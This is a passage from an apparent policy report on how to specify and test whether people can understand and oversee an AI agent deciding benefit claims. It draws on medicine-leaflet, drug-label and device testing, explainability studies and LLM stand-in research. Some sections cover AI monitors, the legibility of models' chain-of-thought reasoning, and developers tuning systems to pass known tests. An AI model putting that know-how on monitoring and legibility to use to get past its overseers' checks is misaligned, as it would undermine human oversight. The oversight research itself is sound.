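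The 16 people who answer one question correctly also may not be the same 16 who answer the next. In *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet*, Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011) used the method on a sheet for people considering whether to join a leukaemia drug trial. After two revisions, 20 of the 21 questions met the 16-out-of-20 standard, but only 10 of the 20 participants answered everything correctly. If a claimant needs to understand the reason for a hold, the rule behind it and the deadline for disputing it, missing any one of them could cost her the payment. A pass mark for her letter should therefore count the people who understand all the essential points.

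Even so, testing can lead to much better documents. Knapp and colleagues then randomly assigned 123 people aged 55 or over to the original sheet or the revised one. Of the 116 they interviewed, 66% of those with the revised sheet understood all 21 points, compared with 15% of those with the original. The revision also drew on the researchers' skill in writing and design, so the improvement wasn't due to testing alone. The participants were also only imagining that they had leukaemia, which is much less frightening than having it.

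Results across the EU have been more modest. Van Dijk, Patrício Monteiro and colleagues (2014), in *Study on the Package Leaflets and the Summaries of Product Characteristics*, reported that leaflets had become clearer since testing began, but that their language was often still too complex. They identified two gaps in the process. A company has to test its leaflet in only one language, and translators sometimes turn the plain wording back into formal wording. Regulators also sometimes ask for last-minute changes that nobody tests.

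*Readability Analysis of the Package Leaflets for Biological Medicines* reached a more pessimistic conclusion, finding no improvement in readability between 2007 and 2013, but it relied on readability formulas. Knapp and colleagues object that such formulas mostly measure word and sentence length, ignore layout, and don't involve asking anyone to read the document.

Both gaps that van Dijk and colleagues found would probably be wider at the benefits office, because its claimants speak many languages and one update to the agent could change every letter at once.

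### Applying a drug label to a person

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires a label comprehension study before a company can sell a drug without a prescription. Buyers of such a drug may have only the label to guide them, so they need to understand it and apply it to themselves. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) suggests questions about invented people, such as whether John, who has diabetes, may take the drug. Because a participant who guesses will be right half the time, the interviewer then asks why.

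Participants can consult the label throughout, so they don't need to memorise it. The guidance also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the answer may choose the one that sounds responsible. "Contact the office" would be equally tempting in a test of the cleaner's letter.

The company sets a target for each main message in advance, according to how much harm a misunderstanding could do. To allow for chance, the lower end of the result's 95% confidence interval must be above the target. If 368 of 400 participants (92%) understood a warning, the lower end would be about 89%, and the label would miss a 90% target. The study also needs enough people with low literacy for the company to report their results separately. The FDA expects the company to test participants' reading, since years of schooling don't reliably show how well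 someone reads.

A product can be approved even if its label misses a comprehension target. *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill* reports that only nine of the 14 main messages about a contraceptive pill met the 90% threshold. At least 85% of participants understood each of the other five, and the FDA approved the pill. Excusing near misses seems reasonable when there is other evidence, but a rule on AI oversight should state in advance who may excuse one and on what grounds. Otherwise, people could negotiate the pass mark after seeing the results.

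A study of a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, came closer to testing how people would act. The FDA says it had 710 participants. An FDA official told RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, that participants had to imagine using the drug on a friend and say aloud what they would do. The interviewer ticked off the steps on a checklist. Citeline's *FDA's OTC Naloxone Model Labels Confirmed In CONFER Study* reports that some participants did not say they would call the emergency services straight after giving the dose, which worried officials. Asking those participants whether the label mentioned the emergency services might well not have revealed the problem.

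*The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reviews a label study of lovastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. More than 90% of participants understood what the drug was for, how much to take and how often. But other people had to decide whether lovastatin was right for them, which meant combining their age, cholesterol level, medical history, other medicines and more. Of the 209 who thought they could start it immediately, only three met every condition on the label.

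Catlin and Brass point out that small departures from a label often do no harm, so the 1% figure probably overstates the danger. It still gives reason to worry about the cleaner's letter, because she has to combine her weekly pay, the number of paydays in May, the four-week rule and the figure she declared. Even if nine in ten claimants understood each fact separately, most might still fail to see that the hold was wrong.

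### Using a medical device

The FDA expects medical device makers to test their products by having people use them under observation. The final test, known as human factors validation, covers *critical tasks*, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) explains that the maker of a new device can submit its reasons for concluding that the device has no critical tasks instead of a test report. A benefits regulator could likewise exempt routine reminders from testing.

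In its 2016 guidance, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device, or differ in ways that would probably affect how they use it. A device for both nurses and patients would therefore need at least 30 participants. By the same logic, a good result from the office's caseworkers would not show how well its claimants would do.

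The manufacturer's own employees can't normally take part in the tests. Participants get the same training as real users, then a break of an hour or more, since people forget some of what they learn. A developer who tested caseworkers straight after their half-day course would overestimate how well they'd understand the system later.

The figure of 15 comes from a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, which the guidance describes. Faulkner had 60 people use a piece of software, then checked how many of its known problems smaller samples of them would have found. Samples of five found 86% on average, but the worst found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average, and the worst found 90%.

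A test with 15 participants is useful for finding problems but can't reliably measure how often they occur. If one user in 20 makes a certain mistake, there is a 46% chance that none of the 15 will make it. The FDA therefore sets no numerical pass mark. Testers investigate every error on a critical task, ask the participant how it happened, and look for its cause in the design. A manufacturer that proposes a better manual or more training has to supply new data showing that the change works.

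The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) replaced the 2016 version in August. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the revision updated definitions and documentation rules but did not change the central process.

Testing the benefits agent would require both American approaches, at different times. Watching 15 caseworkers use an early version of the screen would show the developer that they don't open the payroll record, and why. A regulator would need a larger study with a numerical target, like the studies for drug labels, to certify that caseworkers find 90 of 100 wrongful holds.

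### Predicting what an AI system will do

Unlike a leaflet, which stays the same for every reader, the benefits agent produces a new decision for every claim, so someone who understands it should be able to predict what it will do next. Researchers call a system *simulatable* if a person can predict its output on new cases. This is close to Barbiero and colleagues' definition of interpretability, in which the user's answer has to match the model's.

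A fair test is harder to design than it sounds. The agent holds 2.5% of claims in April, so somebody who predicted "pay" every time would be right for 97.5% of them without knowing anything about it. The tester also can't show the agent's explanation of a claim and then ask for its decision on the same claim, because the explanation may give the answer away. And people may learn something from the examples alone, so the tester needs a comparison group who see the examples without explanations:

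benefit of the explanation = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) trained 32 students and collected more than 2,100 of their predictions about models that classified film reviews and census records. In some tasks, the students predicted what a model would do with a new case. In others, they predicted how its output would change if somebody altered the case. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found clear benefits in only two situations. LIME, which estimates how much each input mattered, helped students predict the model's decisions on census records. A method based on showing similar examples helped them with altered cases. The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped.

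Being able to predict a model's output accurately may not help people notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People saw a model's estimates of New York apartment prices. The models gave identical estimates but used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and the screen either showed or hid the calculation.

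As expected, people who saw a simple calculation were best at predicting the model's estimate. But people who could see the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much to take in. This is a problem for anyone who wants one test for every reader. A caseworker who could see exactly how the agent added up her claimants' income might predict every hold and still fail to catch the wrong ones.

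Online participants pricing apartments aren't trained caseworkers, and a caseworker who knows the four-week rule can check the calculation against it. But experts can still misunderstand what they are shown. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed and observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197. Many trusted interpretability tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. A tester therefore can't assume from an auditor's job title that the auditor understands a file.

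In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with the model's explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

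The researchers then reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model was. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the wording of an explanation can help as well as mislead. The models in the study are old, but there is no obvious reason why readers would be less impressed by length when a better model writes the text, and better prose might even make the problem worse.

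### Which measure suits which reader

A tester can therefore measure several different things and call them understanding. The table applies five of them to the benefits agent. The last column gives a way to pass each test without understanding what is wrong with the hold on the cleaner's claim.

| Measure | What the tester asks | How someone could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "Do you understand why this claim is on hold?" | The letter reads clearly, so she says yes |
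| Recall | "How much did the employer report?" | She remembers €1,390 |
| Prediction | "Would the agent hold this claim?" | She knows that it adds up every payday, and assumes that it should |
| Error detection | "Is this hold right or wrong?" | She answers "wrong" every time |
| Successful challenge | "Get this decision corrected if it is wrong" | The office releases any claim that somebody disputes |

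Self-report is the easiest measure of understanding to collect, and the weakest. In *Nutrition Label Literacy, Socio-Demographic Correlates, and Perceived Barriers Among Adult Consumers*, a study of 400 people in Islamabad, just over half said they were confident about reading nutrition labels. On a test, 73% of this confident group had limited or marginal scores. The figure for everyone else works out at about 90%, so confidence was somewhat related to test scores, but far too weakly to certify understanding.

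Asking people what they think is still useful while a developer is designing a screen. According to the FDA's device guidance, some users make several errors without noticing any, while others make none but can point to the part that nearly misled them. A tester who only counted errors would miss these near-mistakes.

Recall matters for the few things a person has to know without looking them up, such as how to stop the agent in an emergency. For most other purposes, readers will have the document in front of them, so a recall test would mostly reward good memory.

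The best measure of the claimant's understanding is whether she can successfully challenge a wrong decision about herself. She doesn't need to predict the agent's future decisions. A tester could give participants a letter and a set of payslips, ask them to respond as they would at home, and pass the responses to a reviewer who applies the office's rules. Some of the holds should be correct. Otherwise, a letter that led everyone to dispute the hold would get a perfect score, even though using it would make the office spend its time rejecting hopeless challenges.

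The right answers have to come from the office's rules, as they do in a test of the agent's behaviour. In a medicine leaflet test, they come from the leaflet, whose medical content a regulator reviews separately. If the letter were tested that way, the cleaner would pass just by sending in her payslips as it asks, even though the payslips would seem to prove the agent right.

A challenge can fail for reasons unrelated to the letter, such as a careless reviewer, so the tester can also record whether the participant identified the right ground, here the fifth payday. If many participants identify it and still lose, the office needs to change how it reviews challenges, since a clearer letter wouldn't help them.

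Error detection is a suitable test for the caseworker because her job is to tell wrongful holds from correct ones, and her pass mark already covers both kinds of mistake. A prediction test would be a poor substitute, given the apartment-price results.

It is difficult to decide how many wrongful holds to include in a test. In a normal month, only about 20 of the office's 1,000 holds are wrong. If half of the holds in the test are wrong, caseworkers will soon notice and look harder than usual. At the normal rate of 2%, the tester needs 5,000 claims to get 100 wrongful holds. A practical answer is to use a short test with many errors to compare two versions of a screen, then plant a few invented claims in the ordinary queue over several months to find out how many errors caseworkers catch in practice. Caseworkers should know that the office does this, but not which claims are invented.

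The auditor needs a prediction test followed by an error-detection test. The tester would give her the developer's file and a set of unusual claims, such as one from a month with five paydays and one from somebody who changed jobs mid-month. She would predict what the agent does with each claim, and the tester could check her answers by running the agent. If she can't predict the agent's decisions, the file is probably missing something. She would then mark the decisions that break the office's rules, including payments the agent should have held.

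### When developers write to the test

A developer who knows what the test contains will design for it. Suppose the test uses claims from months with five paydays. The developer could add an on-screen warning for those months, and caseworkers would find nearly every wrongful hold in the test. But they might be no better at noticing other errors, such as an employer recording someone else's overtime under a claimant's name.

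Some of this is what a regulator wants. If a drug company rewrites its leaflet until patients can find the advice on overdoses, the patients benefit, whatever the company's motive. The warning about paydays would help real claimants too. But a test covers only part of the reader's job, and a developer who knows which part can neglect the rest.

Under the leaflet rules, the company decides which information is essential, writes the questions and may run the interviews itself. The guideline that AKPPM republishes forbids "easy or trivial questions" intended to ensure success, and the company must send its questions and the participants' answers to the regulator. An official can then spot an easy question but will find it harder to notice that a difficult one is missing.

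Unseen cases are a stronger safeguard. A regulator could publish the task, the pass mark and some practice claims, while keeping the test claims secret and replacing them after each use. Some test claims should contain kinds of error that the practice claims don't. Developers could still prepare, just as learner drivers can when examiners publish the skills they will test but not the route. Developers can fairly demand that the secret claims resemble ones the office could really receive.

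Secret cases don't help if the developer picks the readers. It could, for example, test the caseworkers' screen on payroll accountants. Recruitment can also produce the wrong sample without bad intent. NCHR, a health research and advocacy group, told an FDA hearing on the contraceptive pill that the agency had asked for a third of participants to have limited literacy, and that several studies had far fewer. NCHR acknowledged that such people are hard to recruit. They are also the most likely to misread a label, so a study with too few of them will usually make the label seem clearer than it is.

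For the naloxone study, the FDA wrote the label itself and paid a contractor to test it. A benefits regulator could go further and have an independent tester draw caseworkers at random from the staff rota and claimants from the office's records, including a fixed number who read poorly or use a translation. If the tester can't fill those places, the study should stay open until it can. Nobody should take the same test twice, because someone who has already found the fifth payday will look for it again.

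Someone also has to decide when a test result is no longer valid. Under the FDA's approach, a manufacturer that changes a medical device already on the market analyses the risks of the change and, if necessary, tests the affected tasks again. That works well for an infusion pump that changes every few years. But if the developer updates the benefits agent every month, and each update alters the letters, the office might need a new panel of claimants every month, including people with limited literacy, who are hard to recruit even for a single panel.

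## Whether AI models can stand in for human readers

The benefits office could have a language model read a letter in seconds and estimate how many claimants would understand it, instead of recruiting new readers every time the letter changes. If those estimates were accurate, the office could test every version of every letter.

An *AI stand-in* is a model used in place of human readers to measure what they would understand. By contrast, when an AI monitor is the reference overseer, its own understanding decides whether the agent passes, so a more capable monitor is an improvement. If caseworkers find 55 of 100 wrongful holds on a given screen, a stand-in should find about 55, ideally the same ones, and one that finds 98 has failed. Nobody can assume that a stand-in will match the human readers, just as the European appeal board in T 1193/23 would not assume that ChatGPT read a patent as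 a skilled person would.

### A rubric with a reader in it

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model estimate whether a human could follow another model's chain of thought. The rater scores each text from 0 to 4 on *legibility*, which is whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, and on *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same answer.

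The rubric includes examples based on an English question asking for the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A chain of thought that cites Pythagoras's theorem and works through to 5 gets full marks for both legibility and coverage. The same reasoning in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from.

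This rubric describes its reader more fully than most laws do, as a comparison with the seven specification fields shows.

| Field | The reader in the rubric |
|---|---|
| Identity | The person who gave the model its task |
| Knowledge | That person's language and expertise, though the legibility question refers to a "typical" human |
| Tools | None |
| Access to information | The task and the full chain of thought, not a summary |
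| Time | Not stated |
| Task | Follow the reasoning and reach the model's answer without adding any non-trivial steps |
| Pass mark | A description of each score, but no score that a system has to reach |

The knowledge entry is less precise than it appears. The test problems include graduate-level science questions, which a typical person couldn't follow no matter how clearly a model wrote. Emmons and colleagues also acknowledge that the rater's ability implicitly determines which steps a chain of thought has to spell out. A stronger rater will find more steps obvious, so a model's coverage score could rise just because the rater changed.

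The missing time limit matters for the caseworker because she has ten minutes for the whole claim. The rubric doesn't penalise length or wrong turns, so 3,000 words of notes on the cleaner's claim could get full marks. At 15,000 words an hour, she would need 12 minutes to read them.

The rater also scores only the reasoning behind correct answers. Emmons and colleagues wanted to keep a model's general ability from affecting the scores, which is sensible for their purpose. At the benefits office, the same rule would exclude the cleaner's claim and every other wrongful hold.

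### What the scores show

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's own models, scored 99.8% for legibility and 99.4% for coverage, where 100% means a rating of 4 every time. Qwen3 235B scored lowest of the five models, at 97.3% and 95.3%. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the rater, the researchers repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model. The pattern was similar, but Qwen's legibility score fell to 93.6%, a drop of nearly four points, which is larger than the gap between any two models' original legibility scores.

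Emmons and colleagues first tested the rater on a chain of thought about balancing a chemical equation, which a person had judged perfect. They damaged it by hand, replacing explanations with flowery nonsense or deleting steps, and improved the rater's instructions until its scores matched the ones they expected. They then took a larger set of problems and encoded the text, rewrote it in an invented language or removed paragraphs, and the scores fell as expected.

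So the rater can tell prose from gibberish and notice when large parts of an argument are missing. The researchers did not compare its scores with those of a human panel, so the results don't show whether real people could follow the prose. They describe their validation as preliminary and accept that the scores might overestimate how easy a model is to monitor in practice.

The closest human evidence is less favorable to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that the Google rater had given 99.2% for legibility. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate written reasoning about the timing of events, with 25 people for each of four kinds of text. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, people gave DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning about 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for reasoning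 that an algorithm had generated from the relevant facts.

The two studies used different tasks and scales, and people's ratings of their own understanding are weak evidence. Participants also rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 4.65 out of 5 for mental demand, so perhaps they could have followed it with enough effort. Reasoning that takes such effort to follow would still count as a success under the Google rubric, but a caseworker with 40 claims to check might give up on it.

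Later work has come closer to testing comprehension by checking whether a reader can use the reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had small language models finish problems from the opening of a stronger model's chain of thought. They repeated this with longer and longer openings and averaged the small models' accuracy. Across 12 reasoning models and about 84,000 chains of thought, GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems but ranked 11th on this measure. The Google rater had given that model 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage.

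A chain of thought can apparently satisfy a strong rater but be of little use to a weak reader. A small language model is also a poor substitute for a caseworker, because the two may struggle with different steps. Roytburg and colleagues set out to measure legibility to weaker models, so their ranking can't show which model people would find easiest to follow.

Developers have also replaced most of the models that the Google team scored in 2025. A forum post, *The unintelligibility is ours*, notes that published reasoning excerpts from some later OpenAI models still contain odd vocabulary, and that OpenAI reported more language mixing in GPT-5.3-Codex than in earlier models. This would lower a model's score under the rubric, so anyone relying on such scores should run the rater again on current models.

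### What matters to people, and how much

A model can play the reader instead of grading the text. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) reran three published experiments on how the public judges legal questions, using simulated people and collecting nearly 10,000 decisions. Each simulated person was a separate session with a language model, with no memory of the others. Arbel ran each experiment with and without personas, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high-school education who leans Democrat, and based the main results on the runs with personas.

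In two of the experiments, Arbel assigned different versions of a story and compared the answers. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by reproducing legal texts, or by detecting what the researcher changed and answering accordingly.

One experiment was Jaeger's study of negligence. Like Jaeger's participants, the simulated people gave more weight to common practice than to the cost of a precaution, but both factors affected their ratings more. Learning that most others took the precaution raised real people's ratings of negligence by about 5 points on a 21-point scale and simulated people's ratings by 9.7. Cost changed real people's ratings by 1.1 points, which could have been chance, and simulated people's by 4.4.

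Another experiment concerned a shopper who buys something only to earn reward points. The clerk lies either about what the product is or about whether it earns points. People think the lie about points matters more to the shopper, yet they think he consented more after that lie than after the lie about the product. Seven of the eight models matched people on each judgement, which is impressive because legal doctrine would suggest the opposite about consent. But on a seven-point scale, people rated the shopper's consent at 4.7 after the lie about points, while the models rated it at 2.4.

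For the last experiment, ordinary people and legal professionals had both judged a hidden fee of $2.99. Both groups ranked enforceability highest, then consent, then fairness. All eight models gave the same ordering, so it doesn't show whether they had absorbed the public's views or the professionals'. Overall, five of the eight models were closer to the public than to the professionals, but a split like that could easily be chance.

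Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than at answering "how much should we adjust". A regulator could use them to choose between two product warnings, or to decide whether a full survey is worth commissioning. Arbel cites an estimate that a survey costs the US government $65,000.

But a pass mark depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that adding the five payments to the cleaner's letter raises the share of claimants who can contest a wrongful hold from 50% to 70%. A stand-in that doubled this effect, roughly as Arbel's models did with common practice, would put the share at 90%. The letter would then meet a 90% target even though only 70% of real claimants could contest a wrongful hold.

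### Answers that are too alike

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 questions about quantities, 13 of them from Tobia's study of what people consider reasonable. About half of the people said what amount they considered reasonable, and the rest said what amount they considered ideal. Each model answered each question 20 times, always giving the amount it judged reasonable.

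The models' answers mostly stayed within the range of the human answers, but the two sets differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, usually by a moderate amount. Some of the differences in the median answer were directional.

| What is reasonable? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
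| Minutes a police traffic stop takes | 12 | 15 |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |

The ninefold gap on detention seems to contradict Patel and colleagues' claim that no average answer from the models was wildly different from the human one. They see signs that the models lean towards government and corporations, but stress that they didn't design the questions to detect this. The possible lean matters at the benefits office, which is part of the government, because a model standing in for claimants might rate the office's reasons for a hold as more convincing than claimants would.

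The models also varied less than people did. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, they almost always answered 24 hours. A regulator with a 90% target needs to know about the tenth of claimants who struggle most, and simulated readers who all give the same answer can't represent those people, even if that answer is a good average.

Across all the questions, the models' answers were closer to those of men than women, white than non-white respondents, people aged 45 or over than younger people, and people with a bachelor's degree than those without. The gaps were small, between 0.10 and 0.25 standard deviations, with the largest for education, and Patel and colleagues rarely found them on single questions. If the office's claimants have less education than the people the models resemble, using a model in place of human readers could make the letters look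 clearer than they are to claimants.

The 26 models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers told them to answer without reasoning and gave them no personas. Newer models with better instructions might do better. Personas don't reliably help, though. In Arbel's negligence experiment, they reduced the models' average error on the effect of cost from 5.6 points to 3.3 but raised it on the effect of common practice from 3.5 to 4.7.

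### Simulating someone who knows less

Judging blame or fairness is also a different task from reproducing a reader's misunderstanding of a letter. To stand in for a claimant who can't tell why the hold is wrong, a model that can identify the reason immediately has to make the mistakes she would make.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) tested simulated pupils against more than 71,000 reading-comprehension answers from 2,359 Norwegian children in grades 4 to 6. Telling leading models to play such children did not produce realistic behaviour. The paper instead proposes limiting the model's memory by letting it extract only a fixed number of points from the text and making it answer the questions from those points alone.

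*KnowledgeGain* (2026) uses a similar approach for science news. A simulated reader answers questions from background knowledge, reads the article, keeps a short memory of it and answers the questions again without the text. The researchers adjusted the simulation to match real readers' answers, but they recommend it only for scoring large numbers of drafts before a final test on people.

A model with limited memory could plausibly imitate a caseworker who has four minutes and remembers only the two totals. But someone would have to set the limit from tests on real caseworkers, and it might not suit a different screen. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) goes further and argues that models fundamentally can't simulate people in situations too far from their training data. That seems too strong as a prediction about every future model, but it is a good reason not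 to assume that a stand-in that worked on last year's letters will work on a letter about a new kind of mistake.

### Agreement with whom

The cheap way to check a stand-in is to compare it with another model, and this can be badly misleading. Researchers often measure agreement between two readers with Cohen's kappa. If *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

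κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models sorted the same items into categories. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, two leading models agreed with each other at 0.60, while people agreed with one another at only 0.17. Anyone who had compared only the models would have thought the categories reliable. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title for ranking the sentences in a document, but it covers only one collection of documents and only readers who had marked a lot of text.

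Raw agreement with people can mislead too. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), two physicians and an AI judge checked 234 answers from a language model for signs that researchers had steered its behaviour. The judge agreed with each physician about 82% of the time, but its kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.36 and 0.26. The physicians agreed with each other 93.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78.

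The paper calls the AI judge a faithful stand-in for a human reader and attributes its low kappas to the small number of positive cases. This explanation isn't convincing, because the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.78 on the same answers. The judge disagreed with each physician nearly three times as often as the physicians disagreed with each other.

Rare faults make this problem worse. In a normal month, only 2% of the benefits agent's holds are wrongful. A stand-in that called every hold correct would agree with a perfect caseworker 98% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

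A fairer comparison accounts for how well people agree with each other. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) compared each of four human raters with the average of the other three and used the result as a ceiling for the AI raters. Claude came closest to the ceiling on the quality people agreed about most and did worst on the one they agreed about least. If people don't agree at all, their ratings can't be used to validate a stand-in, and the study with a kappa of 0.17 came close to that. Comprehension tests largely avoid this problem because they check facts, such as whether a caseworker found the fifth payday.

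### Screening drafts and deciding compliance

The evidence is good enough to use models as stand-ins for readers when screening drafts. A developer with 40 versions of the cleaner's letter could have a model discard the ones that seem hardest to use, then test the best three on claimants. If the model were wrong about one of the three, the claimants' answers would show it.

But the developer shouldn't keep rewriting a letter until the stand-in approves. With enough attempts, it would probably find wording that suits the model's peculiarities but doesn't help human readers. For a similar reason, Emmons and colleagues advise against training models to score well on their rubric.

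Using a stand-in to decide compliance is much riskier because no human test follows to catch its mistakes. None of these studies comes close to justifying it for a system like the benefits agent. Before allowing it, a regulator would need results from the stand-in and from panels of real claimants on the same letters, with the same task and time limit. The developer must not have used those letters to adjust the stand-in. The regulator should check whether the stand-in and the panels agree on which letters meet the pass mark, since a stand-in can be right on average and still be wrong about which letters fail.

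Many of the letters should be ones that fail when tested on people, because wrongly approving such a letter is the most harmful mistake. If the stand-in rejected 29 out of 29 failing letters, the regulator could be about 95% confident that the stand-in would wrongly approve fewer than one in ten failing letters. At 20 readers per letter, testing those 29 would take 580 people, plus more for the letters that pass. This is a lot of work, but without the stand-in, an office that changed five letters a month and tested each on 20 people would need 1,200 people a year.

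The saving would last only while the validation still held. A stand-in that accurately predicts how well confident readers understand a letter may do poorly for people who have limited literacy or read a translation, so the regulator should check those groups separately. It should also repeat the comparison if the model or the kind of letter changes. Even with these checks, it should keep sending a few randomly chosen letters to human panels. A letter that claimants can't use should fail even if the stand-in approved it.

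## A specification worked through for one audit

A panel of claimants can settle whether a letter is good enough only if someone has already written down who belongs on the panel and what its members must be able to do. Suppose the benefits office bought its agent under a contract whose only line on the subject was "the system shall be understandable to its overseers". The developer, the office and a regulator could each read that line in their own favour. *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that governments are giving AI agents work on permits and benefits claims, so such contracts are becoming a practical matter.

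The table replaces the line with four descriptions. In it, the claimant counts as an overseer because she can get a decision about herself reversed. The figures are invented, and another office could reasonably choose different ones.

| Field | Claimant | Caseworker | Outside auditor | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anyone who could receive a hold letter, drawn at random from the office's records | An employee drawn at random from the offices that use the agent | A licensed auditor with no previous connection to the developer or the office | One named and dated model, with its settings |
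| Knowledge | Her own job and pay, but nothing about the agent | The benefit rules and two years of casework, but no statistics | Audit practice, payroll, and the benefit rules on the date of the file | The benefit rules, with no hints about known faults |
| Tools | Payslips, a calculator and the office's phone line | The case software, without an AI assistant | A spreadsheet and the monitor in the next column | Search and calculation software |
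| Access to information | The letter, and her claim file if she asks for it | The claim file, with every payment and its date, and the agent's stated reasons | The developer's full file, the logs, and hold rates by pay cycle | Every log, the chain of thought and the payroll records |
| Time | 30 minutes | Ten minutes per claim | Five working days | One night for each day's claims |
| Task | Tell a wrongful hold from a correct one, and say what is wrong | Decide whether each hold is right, and report any fault that recurs | Predict the agent's decisions on unusual claims, then mark those that break the rules | Flag wrongful holds and payments, with dates and sums that a caseworker can check |
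| Pass mark | More than 80% of each group judge two test letters correctly | More than 80% of caseworkers each spot at least 18 of 20 wrongful holds and overrule at most 1 of 20 correct ones | Three auditors, working separately, each predict at least 18 of 20 decisions and find every planted breach | More than 90% of planted errors, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of correct claims |

The pass marks for claimants and caseworkers each state what one reader must do and what share of readers must do it. The share is needed because a combined total can mislead. Suppose five caseworkers each review 20 wrongful holds. If four of them find all 20 and the fifth finds 10, together they find 90 of 100, but a wrongly held claimant whose file goes to the fifth caseworker has only an even chance of having the error found. The test of 40 claims takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, which just fits into a working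 day. A caseworker whose true rates were exactly 90% and 5% would pass only about half the time, so the test is slightly stricter than it looks.

The caseworker gets the payments themselves because an agent that prepares a file also selects what goes into it. The US tax authority is piloting an agent that would assemble suspected fraud cases for a person to decide, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026). The article covers what the agency must keep so that a taxpayer can ask what the agent left out. In the cleaner's case, that would be five dated payments.

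The monitor has a stricter limit on false alarms than the caseworker because it reads all 40,000 claims a month. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would raise about 400 false alarms a month, and checking them at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours. At the caseworker's 5% limit, checking would take more than 330 hours.

### Rules that already name more than one reader

British public bodies use the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), or ATRS, to publish a two-tier record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. One example in the guidance is a tool that scores people's eligibility for benefits. Tier 1 is for ordinary readers with "only a basic understanding" of such tools, and Tier 2 is for specialists such as journalists, academic researchers and civil society groups, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard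 template* (2021). Government departments must use the standard, and *Designing transparency for government AI* counted 125 published records in 2026.

Tier 1 therefore specifies who the reader is, what they know, and part of their task, which is to understand in general terms what the tool does and how it fits into a decision. It sets no time limit or pass mark. A central team checks that a general audience could follow the wording, but the guidance doesn't describe any test on real readers. The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that in March 2026 it analysed published records to determine how well they increase public understanding, but it can't establish that without also testing the people who read them.

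The cleaner would get little from either tier. She couldn't learn from a record about the agent why it held *her* claim, and she would have to know that the record existed. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) helped to shape the two tiers. The 32 people who completed the research wanted full information to be available somewhere, but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. For the people affected, they preferred a direct notice, such as a letter or a sign. In the ATRS, Tier 1 instead became the summary page of an online record.

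Even a specialist can't examine a tool without knowing it exists. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions refused a request for the list of AI tools it planned to record under the ATRS, and the information regulator, the ICO (2025), ordered it to release the list. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department has also faced years of criticism over an algorithm that looks for benefit fraud. The ATRS guidance lets departments withhold details that would help people cheat. That is reasonable for a public record, but an auditor should still be able to see those details in confidence.

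The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* comes closer to the caseworker and the claimant. Its two readers are the staff who use an AI system's output and the people affected by the decisions, who should get "plausible, accurate, and easily understandable" accounts of the system's logic. Organisations should also know who on their staff is responsible for validating the system's explainability. The checklist includes no way for that person to find out whether an account was understandable. Plausibility is also a slightly odd requirement, since the cleaner's first letter met it.

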